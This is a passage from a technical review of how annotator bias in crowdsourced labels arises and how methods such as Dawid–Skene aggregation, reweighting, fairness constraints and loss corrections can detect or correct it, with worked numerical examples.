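Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, analyse mathematically how majority voting affects the gap between two groups' rates of positive labels. When a small number of annotators all lean the same way, their upper limit on the gap after the vote grows roughly with the square root of the number of annotators. With many annotators, the gap approaches the one in the true labels, provided that the reliable annotators outweigh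 the others. For example, if reliable annotators are right 80% of the time and the rest are always wrong, more than 62.5% of annotators must be reliable. Both results assume that annotators make errors independently, so they do not cover a misreading that annotators share.

### The Dawid–Skene method

Majority voting also gives every annotator equal weight, including someone who calls everything abusive. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced a method that estimates how each annotator errs when nobody knows the right answers. They designed it for medical records, where several doctors may note different things about the same patient. It works in four steps:

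1. Give every item a provisional label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as correct and calculate an error table for each annotator. If the categories are "abusive" and "harmless", the table shows how often the annotator calls abusive posts abusive and how often they call harmless posts abusive. Calculate how common each category is as well.
3. Use the tables to work out the probability that each item belongs to each category.
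4. Recalculate the tables from these probabilities, counting a post that is 70% likely to be abusive as 0.7 of an abusive post. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the figures stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that an item's true category is k is proportional to

π(k) × θ₁(k, a₁) × θ₂(k, a₂) × θ₃(k, a₃) × …,

where π(k) is the share of items in category k, a₁ is the first annotator's answer, and θ₁(k, a₁) is how often that annotator gives this answer when the true category is k.

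Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example with two categories, which we can call "abusive" (20% of posts) and "harmless" (80%). Three annotators have these error tables:

| Annotator | Calls abusive posts abusive | Calls harmless posts abusive | Answer for this post |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | Abusive |
| Second | 65% | 30% | Abusive |
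| Third | 90% | 20% | Harmless |

For "abusive", the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. For "harmless", it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The post therefore has only an 11% probability of being abusive (0.00975 out of 0.08655), even though two of the three annotators labeled it abusive. The probability is low because abusive posts are rare in this example and the third annotator, who labeled the post harmless, seldom misses one.

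The method can also use labels from people who are often wrong. If someone labels nearly every post abusive, that label is weak evidence, but an occasional "harmless" from the same person may be strong evidence. An annotator whose answers are unrelated to the posts has no effect on the result.

In simulations for *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid–Skene recovered the correct label 6 to 7 percentage points more often than majority voting. The advantage was 8.7 to 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, and 3.0 to 3.5 points when no annotator was adversarial. The simulated annotators voted independently, as the method assumes.

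Real annotators may not fit that assumption. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) shows that Dawid–Skene can succeed when most workers are spammers and majority voting fails, but that it is more sensitive to wrong assumptions about how people err. Dawid–Skene also needs enough answers from each person to estimate their error table. Singer and colleagues used online comments with a median of four labels each to test a related method that calculates the tables from known correct labels. Majority voting did better, which they attribute to reliable annotators, many of whom had labelled only a few comments.

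### A bias that most annotators share

Suppose five annotators label 1,000 posts, of which 400 are abusive and 600 harmless. Of the harmless posts, 100 are written in a dialect, and four of the annotators label all 100 abusive. Those four label the other 900 posts correctly. The fifth annotator understands the dialect and labels every post correctly.

Majority voting labels 500 posts as abusive, including the 100 harmless posts in the dialect. Dawid–Skene starts from these labels, so its estimates of each annotator's error rates are wrong.

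| | Harmless posts called abusive | Abusive posts called harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Four annotators, real errors | 17% | 0% |
| Four annotators, estimated errors | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth annotator, real errors | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth annotator, estimated errors | 0% | 20% |

The only accurate annotator now appears to miss a fifth of the abusive posts, while the other four appear perfect. Further rounds don't change anything, because the tables and the labels are already consistent. The final labels for the 100 posts are wrong but have a probability close to 1.

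A high probability from this method is therefore weak evidence that a label is unbiased. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to crowdworkers' judgements of what a word means in a sentence. For 42 of the 45 words, 80% of the labels had an estimated probability above 99%, even though trained annotators had agreed poorly on many of the words. Those figures are reliable only if the crowdworkers didn't share misunderstandings.

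Some researchers use reference labels to guide the method. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset for testing models on video and sound, keeps the labels of a trusted subset fixed and uses them to calculate each annotator's first error table. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses 400 human labels as a starting point for combining the answers of two language models.

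In the example with five annotators, an expert check of 100 random posts would include about 10 of the mislabelled ones. That is enough to reveal the bias, but the other 90 might stay mislabelled. The new tables would show each of the four annotators wrongly flagging one harmless post in six. Because the method assumes independent errors, it would put the chance of all four flagging the same harmless post at 1 in 1,296. If it also estimated that the fifth annotator misses 1% of abusive posts, it would still rate the disputed posts about 90% likely to be abusive.

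Singer and colleagues' separate error tables for each group of posts would solve this if the experts checked enough posts in the dialect. The tables would show that the four annotators call those posts abusive whether they are or not, so the fifth annotator's answer would determine the label. A random sample may contain too few posts from a small group, so the experts would need to check extra ones. Without reference labels, separate tables would not help, because the four would still outvote the fifth on every post in the dialect.

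*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid–Skene for combining labels from language models with different error patterns. The method would not remove a bias the models share, such as the dialect gaps Törnberg found.

Singer and colleagues also offer a correction that needs no reference labels. It adjusts each group's cut-off until positive labels are almost equally common in both groups, which is demographic parity applied to the labels. This is useful if there is good reason to think the true rates are equal. If the true rates differ, the correction adds errors of its own. In the researchers' tests, it generally reduced F1.

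### One correct label or several

All these methods estimate one correct label for each item. Passonneau and Carpenter call a reliable label of this kind the ultimate goal of annotation. Other researchers object that some questions have no single answer, so they would keep each annotator's judgement.

The case for using a single label is strongest when the question has a correct answer. If two doctors disagree about whether a scan shows a tumour, one of them is wrong, and a model that learns to predict both opinions learns the mistake too. A single standard can also be fairer when an organisation applies a rule. A platform has to either remove a post or leave it up, and users can reasonably expect the same decision whoever reviews it. They can also read and challenge a written rule, which is harder with a mixture of annotators' opinions.

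Preserving every judgement can also preserve prejudice. In the study by Sap and colleagues, people with racist beliefs gave lenient ratings to prejudiced posts, and a system that gives every perspective equal weight would count those ratings as a legitimate view. Someone still has to decide which disagreements the system should preserve, and a written standard at least lets others see that decision.

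The case for several labels is strongest for questions like offensiveness. Sap and colleagues argue that the same text isn't equally toxic for everyone, so a single label from a few raters doesn't show whose view it represents. Suppose 80 outsiders and 20 members of a targeted group read a post, and 10% of the outsiders and 90% of the members find it offensive. Only 26 of the 100 readers are offended, so the majority label is "not offensive". A developer who sees only that label can't tell that the post offends almost everyone it targets. Recruiting a representative sample doesn't solve this, because the people a post targets may be a small minority of the population.

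A single label is suitable when annotators are applying a written rule, or when the answer can be checked against a record or measurement, as with a diagnosis or someone's identity. Keeping each annotator's judgement separate makes sense for studying how different audiences react, or for building a filter that users can adjust to their own tolerance. Some projects need both. A platform could study how groups react to certain posts before it writes a rule, then ask annotators to apply the rule consistently.

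### Predicting individuals and groups

*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes three ways to predict each annotator's answer. Researchers can train a separate model for every annotator, one model that outputs everyone's answers, or a shared model with a separate final layer for each person. They can also give a single model a code for the annotator along with the text. Jury learning, a 2022 method described in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), uses information about the text, the individual annotator and the annotator's demographic groups. A developer can then choose a "jury" of annotators and see the model's prediction of how they would vote.

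Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested which information about annotators helps a model predict their labels. They combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators in the United States. They trained versions of the language model Llama 3 on the text alone, the text plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus a code identifying the annotator. They repeated each experiment 30 times.

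When the test used new texts but annotators the model had seen in training, demographic information improved the predictions a little and the annotator's code improved them much more. Adding demographics to the code made no substantial difference. When the annotators were new, demographics and codes improved predictions negligibly, if at all, over the text alone. A code can't help with an annotator the model hasn't seen, but demographics should have helped if the model had learned how groups tend to answer.

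The researchers found a likely reason in the first test, where the model had apparently used unique demographic profiles to recognise individuals. Demographics helped most for people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data, and gave no consistent benefit for people with common combinations.

Demographics may be more useful for predicting averages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, used three datasets with an average of 8.7 to 81 labels per item. The table shows results for the language models they trained. Accuracy is the average of the accuracies on "offensive" and "not offensive" answers, so guessing would score 50%. The other columns give the squared error in predicting the share of people who found a text offensive (lower is better).

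| Information given to the model | Accuracy for individuals | Error for groups | Error for all annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 58.3% | 0.198 | 0.120 |
| Text and demographics | 58.0% | 0.179 | 0.095 |
| Text and demographics, with reasoning about their effect | 56.5% | 0.181 | 0.075 |

Demographics didn't help predict individuals' answers, but they reduced the prediction error for groups and for annotators as a whole. Wang and colleagues explain that each answer combines a general reaction to the text, a small shift related to demographics, and personal variation. Personal variation dominates a single answer but mostly cancels out in an average. If its variance is σ² for one person, it is σ²/n for the average of n people, while the demographic shift remains.

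Part of the improvement may have a simpler cause. A model that sees only the text gets the same input for every annotator, so its yes-or-no answers will tend to average close to 0 or 1 even when people are divided. However, Wang and colleagues also asked the models to estimate directly how a broad population would react, and adding demographics made those estimates more accurate too.

Both studies warn against treating a demographic group as having one opinion. In the datasets that Wang and colleagues used, no single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same item. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was 63% to 71%. A model that answers "as a Black woman" or "as a man over 60" would therefore misrepresent many people in that group.

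Group differences can matter despite these small figures. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another find a post offensive. Two people from the same group will agree 52% of the time and two from different groups 48%, a gap of only 4 points, yet the majorities of the two groups disagree. Reporting the spread of answers within each group, as well as its average, would show both the difference between the groups and how many members depart from their group's typical answer.

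### Pay, privacy and exposure to abuse

Collecting more labels per item costs more, but cheap labels can mean poor pay for the people who provide them. Passonneau and Carpenter report that trained students cost about 70 cents per sentence, usually for one label, while crowdworkers cost 33 cents per sentence for 20 to 25 labels. They found no evidence that a student's label was more informative than a crowdworker's. But each crowdworker's label cost only about 1.5 cents. At that rate, someone would have to label about 800 sentences an hour, or one every four or five seconds, to earn the $12 an hour that *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* paid in 2025. By contrast, Barrett and colleagues paid crowdworkers $8.50 for a half-hour task with six images.

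Rahman and colleagues paid about $5,000 to have three annotators label each of their 9,667 tweets, or roughly 17 cents per label. At that price, using nine annotators per tweet would cost about $10,000 more. If the annotators share a misreading, spending some of that money on expert checks would be more useful.

Recording more about annotators creates a privacy risk. The study by Orlikowski and colleagues used only four characteristics, and some combinations still belonged to just one person in the test data. A dataset that links such a profile to someone's answers about politics or race could reveal their views to anyone who recognises them, even with names removed. Publishing broad age bands or only group totals would reduce the risk but make it harder for other researchers to reweight the labels or study disagreement.

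Labelling abusive content can also harm annotators. Rahman and colleagues warn that sustained exposure to disturbing material may pose health risks, which they say earlier work on hate speech datasets had largely overlooked. To make their own labelling more efficient, they used existing models to find tweets that were likely to be hateful. Of the tweets they selected, 14.1% were hateful, compared with less than 3% in a random sample, so each annotator saw about five times as much hate speech per hundred tweets. Asking three people first, and more only when they disagree, would limit cost and exposure, but it would miss any bias that all three share.

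## Training on labels that may be biased

Careful annotation helps only with labels not yet collected. Many developers inherit a dataset whose annotators they can no longer reach, and relabelling it may cost too much. These developers can still change how a model learns from the existing labels. Every method for doing this assumes something about how the annotators erred, and can make the model worse if that assumption is wrong.

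### Weighting the examples

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that annotators try to be accurate but are biased against a group. In their model, the true labels meet some fairness criterion, such as demographic parity, and the recorded labels violate it by a certain amount. They assume that the recorded labels are the closest to the true ones among all labellings with that much unfairness. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

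For demographic parity, it follows that the annotators multiplied the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in the group. Suppose the factor is one half. Someone whose true chance of being positive is 80% (odds of 4 to 1) then gets a positive label 67% of the time (2 to 1), and someone with a true chance of 20% gets one 11% of the time. Giving the group's positive labels twice the weight of its negative ones undoes this. In general, the weights are

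e^λ / (1 + e^λ) for a positive label and 1 / (1 + e^λ) for a negative one,

where λ measures how strongly the annotators leaned. Nobody knows λ in advance, so the procedure finds it by trial:

1. Set λ to zero, which weights all labels equally, and train a classifier.
2. Measure how far the group's rate of positive predictions falls below the overall rate.
3. Raise λ in proportion to the shortfall and recalculate the weights.
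4. Retrain the classifier, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.

Jiang and Nachum prove that with the right λ, this is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that some kinds of cases count for more than their real share. They leave the labels unchanged because changing them might legally count as training on falsified data. The same worry led Chen and Joo to use muscle movements to guide training instead of changing the labels.

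The table gives the results for demographic parity. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between a group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate.

| Dataset | Error, uncorrected | Error, reweighted | Gap, uncorrected | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank (marketing) | 9.4% | 9.6% | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 31.5% | 35.4% | 20.5 | 1.6 |
| Crime (local crime rates) | 11.6% | 30.1% | 42.1 | 1.1 |
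| German (credit risk) | 24.9% | 25.2% | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| Adult (income) | 14.2% | 16.5% | 11.7 | 0.4 |

Across these datasets and four fairness criteria, reweighting gave the smallest violation in 15 of 20 comparisons. In the Crime data, however, the error rose from 12% to 30%. Error here means disagreement with the dataset's own labels, so some of the new errors are correct answers if the labels are as biased as the method assumes, but the model has become much worse if they are accurate. The table doesn't show which is true.

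Jiang and Nachum also tested their correction on handwritten digits, for which the true labels were known. They changed 20% of the training labels to "2", then reweighted the training examples until the classifier predicted "2" for 10% of images. Its accuracy on correct labels was 96.2%, compared with 88.2% without the correction and 97.9% for a classifier trained on the true labels. The correction helped even though the errors didn't follow the pattern it assumes, in which bias changes the odds of a label but cannot make an obvious 7 a possible 2. However, the test relied on knowing that 10% was the right target, which developers with a biased dataset usually don't know.

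### One weight for group B

In the flip model, annotators turn a fixed share of group B's true positives into negatives. This model shows when a single weight is enough. In the earlier example, half of each group are true positives, the best rule is wrong about 20% of people, and annotators flip 40% of B's positives, so half of group A's labels are positive but only 30% of B's are. Blum and Stangl consider a developer who believes that the true rates are equal and weights B's positive labels until the odds of a positive label are the same in both groups. The odds are 1 for A and 3/7 for B, so the weight is 7/3.

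| Members of B | Positive labels | Positive labels, weighted | Negative labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 whom the best rule accepts | 240 | 560 | 260 |
| 500 whom the best rule rejects | 60 | 140 | 440 |

Positives now outnumber negatives in the first row but are still a minority in the second, so the classifier again learns the best rule instead of rejecting everyone in B.

Its probabilities are still wrong. The weighted share of positives is 68% in the first row and 24% in the second, but the true shares are 80% and 20%. Flipping labels divided the odds of a positive label by 4.3 in the first row but by only 1.8 in the second, and no single weight can reverse both changes. This matters to a developer who ranks applicants by probability, but not to one who only needs a yes-or-no answer.

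The weight also fails when some of the group is missing from the data. Suppose B has 200 true positives and 600 true negatives, and a perfect classifier could tell them apart. Two thirds of the negatives never enter the dataset, and annotators mislabel half of the positives as negative. The dataset then has 100 positive and 300 negative labels. If A's true rate is also 25%, the two groups' odds already match and the weight is 1. But half of B's true positives are still labeled negative, and if annotators mislabeled any more, the classifier would reject them all.

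### Recovery with an equal opportunity constraint

Blum and Stangl's main result is that a fairness constraint can work in both situations. The developer picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the recorded labels from those whose true positive rates, also measured on the recorded labels, are equal in the two groups. Under certain conditions, that classifier is the best rule for the true labels, and the developer can find it without knowing the flip rate.

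The proof has four steps:

1. The best rule satisfies the constraint because, as explained earlier, the flips leave its true positive rate at 80% in both groups.
2. Take any other classifier that satisfies the constraint. If it both rejects some people whom the best rule accepts and accepts some whom the best rule rejects, undoing the two kinds of change in the right proportion lowers the error without altering the true positive rate.
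3. The remaining candidates depart from the best rule in only one direction, and by the same amount in both groups. Their error changes in a straight line as they depart further, so the lowest error must lie at an end of the line. The winner is therefore the best rule, rejecting everyone or accepting everyone.
4. The conditions of the theorem ensure that the best rule has the lowest error of the three.

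With 1,000 people in each group, the errors on the recorded labels in the example are as follows.

| Classifier for both groups | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule | 200 | 320 | 520 |
| Reject everyone | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| Accept everyone | 500 | 700 | 1,200 |

Without the constraint, the developer would use the best rule for A and reject everyone in B, making 500 errors in total. This violates the constraint because the true positive rates are 80% for A and 0% for B. To reject all of B, the developer would have to reject all of A too, which would add many errors because A's labels are correct.

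The full conditions allow for missing data. If r is group B's share of the population, η the unavoidable error rate, ν the flip rate, and β₊ and β₋ the shares of B's true positives and negatives that enter the dataset, they are

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0 and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

The first ensures that the best rule beats rejecting everyone, and the second that it beats accepting everyone. When nobody is missing, the second always holds and the first simplifies to

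ν < (1 − 2η) / (2r(1 − η)).

The constraint works up to a flip rate equal to the flip model's tipping point divided by B's share of the population. In the example, the tipping point is 37.5%, so the constraint works up to a flip rate of 75% if the groups are the same size. If B is a quarter of the population or less, and the unavoidable error rate is below one third, the constraint works at any flip rate below 100%.

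Equalized odds, a stricter constraint, rules out the best rule because that rule's false positive rate on the recorded labels is 0.20 in A and 0.37 in B. If the groups are the same size and the classifier may decide some cases at random, the lowest-error classifier that satisfies equalized odds keeps the right decisions for B but accepts more unqualified people in A until the false positive rates match. This raises A's real error rate from 20% to 29%.

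Demographic parity, which Blum and Stangl also list as a failure, fails only when people are missing from the data. Flipping labels doesn't change how many people the best rule accepts, which is half of each group in the example. If nobody is missing, demographic parity recovers the best rule as long as the flip rate stays within the same limit that applies to equal opportunity.

### When the constraint fails

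The proof assumes that the best rule accepts the same share of both groups. Suppose it accepts half of A but only 20% of B, because fewer people in B qualify. If it is wrong about 20% of the people it accepts and 20% of those it rejects in each group, it accepts 160 of the 320 qualified people per 1,000 members of B. Its true positive rate is then 50% in B and 80% in A, so equal opportunity rules out the best rule even when every label is correct.

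Flips also have to depend only on the group and the true label. If annotators flip 40% of the true positives that the best rule accepts but none of the others, the rule's measured true positive rate in B drops to 71% (240 of 340), and the constraint excludes it. Errors in both directions cause a similar problem, because some recorded positives are really negatives. This happened in the Adult experiment described earlier, where an equal opportunity constraint made the classifier less accurate for both women and men.

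Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that in Blum and Stangl's setting the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient for recovering the best rule. They also show that recovery still works if the unavoidable error rate varies from case to case, as long as its highest value satisfies the conditions. For data of any kind, they consider a classifier that may abstain on everyone whose true chance of being positive is between 20% and 80%. Under the same conditions, the constraint then leads to the right decisions on everyone else, provided that those decisions have equal true positive rates in both groups.

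Sharma and Deshpande also study repeated bias, for instance at several stages of a selection process. Suppose each stage turns 40% of group B's remaining positives into negatives. The total flip rate is 40% after one stage, 64% after two and 78% after three. If the groups are equal in size, the rate after three stages exceeds the 75% limit, and the constrained classifier rejects everyone in both groups.

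The fairness constraints rank differently when mislabelling is deliberate. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, consider an adversary who can replace a share α of the training data with anything. Konstantinov and Lampert had already shown that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can then greatly reduce accuracy, however small α is. Blum and colleagues show that the loss is often smaller if the classifier may decide a fraction of cases by a weighted coin toss. It is then at most proportional to α under demographic parity, as it is with no constraint, and to √α under equal opportunity (if α is 1%, √α is 10%). Under equalized odds, the loss can still be large, however small α is.

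Small groups are the easiest target. If r is the group's share of the population, the adversary can change a classifier's apparent rate of positive predictions in that group by up to

α / ((1 − α)r + α).

Corrupting 1% of the data can shift the rate by 2 percentage points in a group that makes up half the population, and by 17 points in a group that makes up 5%. Under demographic parity, correcting for the false 17-point shift changes decisions for 17% of the smaller group. Those people are less than 1% of the population, so the total loss stays below 1%.

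These guarantees cover any errors that affect a share α of the data, including honest mistakes concentrated in certain cases. They are most useful when errors are rare. In the flip model, annotators mislabel a fifth of all members of B, and a worst-case guarantee for that much error is weak.

### Two explanations for the same labels

All of these corrections need information that the labels don't contain. If 30% of a group's labels are positive, the labels may be accurate, or annotators may have flipped many positives to negatives. Knowing the inputs doesn't show which is true. In the flip model's example, 48% of the labels are positive among 500 members of B and 12% among the other 500. The true shares are 80% and 20% if annotators flipped 40% of the positives, and 48% and 12% if they flipped none.

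Both explanations predict exactly the same data. Let s(x) be the share of positive labels among people with inputs x, and t(x) the true share. If annotators flip positives at a rate ν, then

s(x) = (1 − ν) t(x).

A dataset is enough to estimate s(x), but any flip rate that keeps t(x) = s(x) / (1 − ν) at or below 1 for everyone fits the data equally well. In the example, this allows any flip rate from 0% to 52%, and any true rate in B from 30% to 62.5%. More data would only make the estimate of s(x) more precise, so no statistical test or training method can determine the flip rate from the inputs and labels alone.

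A correction that helps under one explanation can do harm under the other. The table shows the real error rate in B before and after weighting its positive labels by 7/3. In the second dataset, 35% of the labels are positive for 800 members and 10% for the other 200, so the overall share is again 30%. Before weighting, the classifier rejects everyone in both datasets.

| Shares of positive labels in B | 40% of positives flipped: before | 40% of positives flipped: after | Correct labels: before | Correct labels: after |
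|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% and 12% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 32% |
| 35% and 10% | 50% | 37% | 30% | 54% |

With the first dataset, an unnecessary correction loses 2 percentage points and a necessary one gains 30, so a developer who is unsure whether a correction is needed might reasonably make one. With the second, an unnecessary correction loses 24 points and a necessary one gains only 13. These figures count both kinds of error as equally bad, which they seldom are in loans or medical diagnoses.

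Extra information can decide between the explanations. Blum and Stangl infer the flip rate by assuming that A and B have the same true rate of positives. They argue that this is realistic in some cases, such as certain crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but for which the police arrest one group far more often. Without such evidence, the developer is only assuming that the rates are equal. Reference labels from experts provide a more direct test. If experts recheck 100 of B's negative labels, they should find about 29 true positives if annotators flipped 40% of B's positives, and none if the labels are correct.

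Leaving B out of training avoids the need for a flip rate, and it sometimes narrowed the gap in the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues. But it works only if the rule for A also suits B, and establishing that again requires outside evidence.

### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows the annotators' error rates can correct for them exactly, on average. Wang and colleagues, who ran the Adult experiment on mislabelled women, adapt an existing correction to error rates that differ between groups. Let ε₊ be the share of a group's true positives that annotators label negative, and ε₋ the share of its true negatives that they label positive. Training normally minimises a loss, here written L₊ if the correct answer is positive and L₋ if it is negative. The correction replaces the loss with

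[(1 − ε₋)L₊ − ε₊L₋] / (1 − ε₊ − ε₋) for an example with a positive label, and

[(1 − ε₊)L₋ − ε₋L₊] / (1 − ε₊ − ε₋) for one with a negative label.

In the flip model's example, ε₊ is 0.4 and ε₋ is 0. Suppose the loss counts errors, and the classifier accepts the 500 members of B whom the best rule accepts. The 240 positive labels contribute −0.4/0.6 each, for a total of −160, and the 260 negative labels contribute 1 each. The sum is 100, the number of true negatives among the 500. If the classifier rejects all 500 instead, the loss is 240/0.6, or 400, the number of true positives. The corrected loss therefore gives the true error counts as well as the right decision, while the single weight of 7/3 gives only the right decision.

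The correction for fairness measures is less sound. Wang and colleagues calculate a group's true positive rate as (1 − ε₊) times the measured true positive rate plus ε₊ times the measured false positive rate. In the example, this gives 63%, although the real rate is 80%. The formula assumes that, once the recorded label is known, the model's prediction reveals nothing more about the true label. But the prediction also depends on the inputs. Among the members of B whose recorded label is negative, the best rule accepts 80% of the true positives and 20% of the true negatives.

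Sharma and Deshpande give a relation that holds in the flip model, in which the measured rate is a mixture of the real ones. Of B's 700 negative labels, 500 are correct and 200 belong to true positives, so the measured false positive rate is

(500/700) × 20% + (200/700) × 80% = 37%.

A developer who knows the flip rate can solve this equation for the real false positive rate.

Wang and colleagues also test a correction called peer loss. It subtracts from each example's loss a multiple of the loss for a randomly paired input and label from the same group. A model gains little from always predicting the more common label, because that works equally well on random pairs. Peer loss requires only the sum of the two error rates.

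To compare the methods, they flipped between 10% and 55% of the labels in several datasets, depending on the group and the true label. They trained every classifier with an equalized odds constraint and tested it on unaltered labels. Both corrections used error rates estimated from the altered labels. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the largest gap between groups in true or false positive rates, in percentage points, and the second is accuracy.

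| Dataset | Unaltered labels | Altered, no correction | Altered, corrected loss | Altered, peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.5; 83.8% | 8.4; 76.1% | 1.4; 76.0% | 1.7; 75.1% |
| Compas, any arrest (four groups) | 5.9; 66.0% | 12.9; 53.7% | 2.5; 58.8% | 1.4; 57.6% |
| Compas, violent crime | 0.4; 60.2% | 7.2; 52.2% | 7.8; 55.4% | 0.7; 52.7% |
| German | 0.7; 74.5% | 2.7; 70.5% | 11.1; 71.5% | 1.6; 70.5% |
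| Law (law students) | 0.6; 90.7% | 2.7; 90.2% | 2.0; 89.9% | 0.6; 90.3% |

Peer loss narrowed the gap in all five rows, and the corrected loss narrowed it in three. Neither consistently restored the lost accuracy. The German dataset has only 1,000 people, which may explain the corrected loss's large gap there.

The error rates came from confident learning, the method that Parikh and colleagues used to flag suspect outlines. Its estimates depend on its assumptions, since the labels alone can't determine the error rates. Applied to the 1,000 members of B in the example, it would estimate that annotators flipped 52% of positives and 12% of negatives. The estimates would be the same if annotators had flipped 40% of positives and no negatives, or if they had made no errors at all, because the method counts unpredictable cases as labelling errors.

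Wang and colleagues measured the harm from an unnecessary correction by applying both methods to the Adult data with no added errors. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.0% with the corrected loss and to 81.2% with peer loss, and the gap between groups grew from 0.5 points to more than 3.5. In the Compas arrest data, the gap narrowed, which they take as a sign that those labels contain more human bias. The result can't confirm this because the test labels came from the same records.

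### Writing the bias down as rules

Adriaensen and colleagues let developers state their assumptions as a short program. In one of their examples, applicants who can repay a loan get it unless a bias intervenes, and the bias affects a given percentage of people from poor neighbourhoods. A neural network predicts who can repay, and the rules convert its prediction into the probability of each recorded decision. Training compares that probability with the actual records. If h is the network's prediction, and the rules include errors in both directions, the probability of a positive label is

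h(1 − ε₊) + (1 − h)ε₋.

If annotators mislabel 40% of positives as negatives and make no errors on negatives, the network learns to predict the true positive share of 80% from a recorded share of 48%. After training, the developer removes the rules and uses the network alone. Because the rules describe only the annotators' errors, the network can keep a real difference between groups that demographic parity would erase.

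The researchers tested the method on records of 856 students, using real exam results as reference labels. In an earlier study, priming had biased annotators against male students before they guessed, from each student's details, whether the student would pass. Trained on these guesses, the method predicted the real results better than the other corrections did, but not as well as a network trained on the real results. When the researchers scored the models against the biased guesses instead, the other corrections looked better, so a developer without exam results would have chosen the wrong method.

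Simpler rules, such as assuming that annotators never passed a student who had failed, worked better than the full set. Only 149 students had failed, so the rate of that error was hard to estimate. In simulations with a true bias rate of 30%, small mistakes in the assumed rate made little difference.

In an experiment with CelebA photographs, incomplete rules achieved only part of the improvement that came from training on cleaned labels. The experiment used the labels for "Mouth Slightly Open", which other researchers had cleaned. Errors in the original labels were related to whether a face was smiling, was blurry or had high cheekbones. Rules for all three attributes improved the model much more than rules for any one of them.

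### Limiting what the model can see

A model can't learn to treat two groups differently if its inputs don't distinguish them. Deleting names and pronouns is rarely enough, as Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) found in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, each with an admissions score from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth, then added a random amount to men's scores and subtracted a random amount from women's. The average amount ranged from 0 to 2.5 points.

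To train a model on such documents, developers often use a general-purpose language model to convert each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers could predict an applicant's gender from these embeddings almost perfectly, with a score of 0.996 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. After they removed explicit signs of gender from the documents, the score was still 0.813. A model trained on the embeddings and the biased scores learned the bias. With a bonus of 2.5 points, the model's top fifth of applicants included almost no women.

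Isley and colleagues replaced the embeddings with answers to 396 questions that admissions staff considered relevant, about topics such as coursework, work experience and the content of recommendation letters. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series answered the questions for each applicant. These answers revealed little about gender, with a score of 0.617. Changing the signs of gender in an application had almost no effect on the resulting model's predictions. At every level of bias, the model also selected the class with the best gender balance and the highest true scores.

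Adding the embeddings back improved predictions of the biased scores but worsened predictions of the true ones. Ordinary testing would therefore have favoured the worse model, as it did in the student experiment.

Two alternatives did less well. Removing all gender-related information from the embeddings pushed the model towards admitting men and women in proportion to their numbers, even though women had somewhat higher scores in this pool. Averaging the predictions for a male and a female version of each applicant's file also penalised women. Before the researchers added any bias, the embedding model scored the female version about 0.6 points higher, and averaging removed that difference. Isley and colleagues suspect that the model used gender as a stand-in for relevant qualities missing from the embeddings, because the original scores showed no significant gender difference after accounting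 for the 396 answers.

The experiment suited the method because the added bias depended only on gender. Annotators can also introduce bias through the criteria they use. In another simulation, the researchers raised the scores of applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The answers included each applicant's subject, so the model learned to favor those subjects, and the true quality of the admitted class fell as the bonus grew. Changing the names and pronouns in an application had no effect on the predictions, so a matched-pair test for gender bias would have missed the problem.

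## Deciding whether a system is robust to annotator bias

A developer who has collected, combined or corrected a set of labels still has to decide whether the resulting system is fit to use. Calling it "robust to annotator bias" means little without numbers. A definition that someone can test is that the system's error rate against reference labels stays within a stated limit, in every group, when the annotators or their error rates change within a stated range. Let e(g, s) be the error rate in group g of a model trained on the labels from scenario s, such as a new pool of annotators or a flip rate of 20%. The system is robust if

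e(g, s) ≤ L

for every group and every scenario in the range, where L is the limit.

Whether a system counts as robust depends as much on the range of flip rates considered as on the limit. In the flip model's example, the error rate in group B jumps from 20% to 50% once annotators flip more than 37.5% of its positives. With a limit of 25%, the system is robust to flip rates of up to 30%, but not to flip rates of up to 40%.

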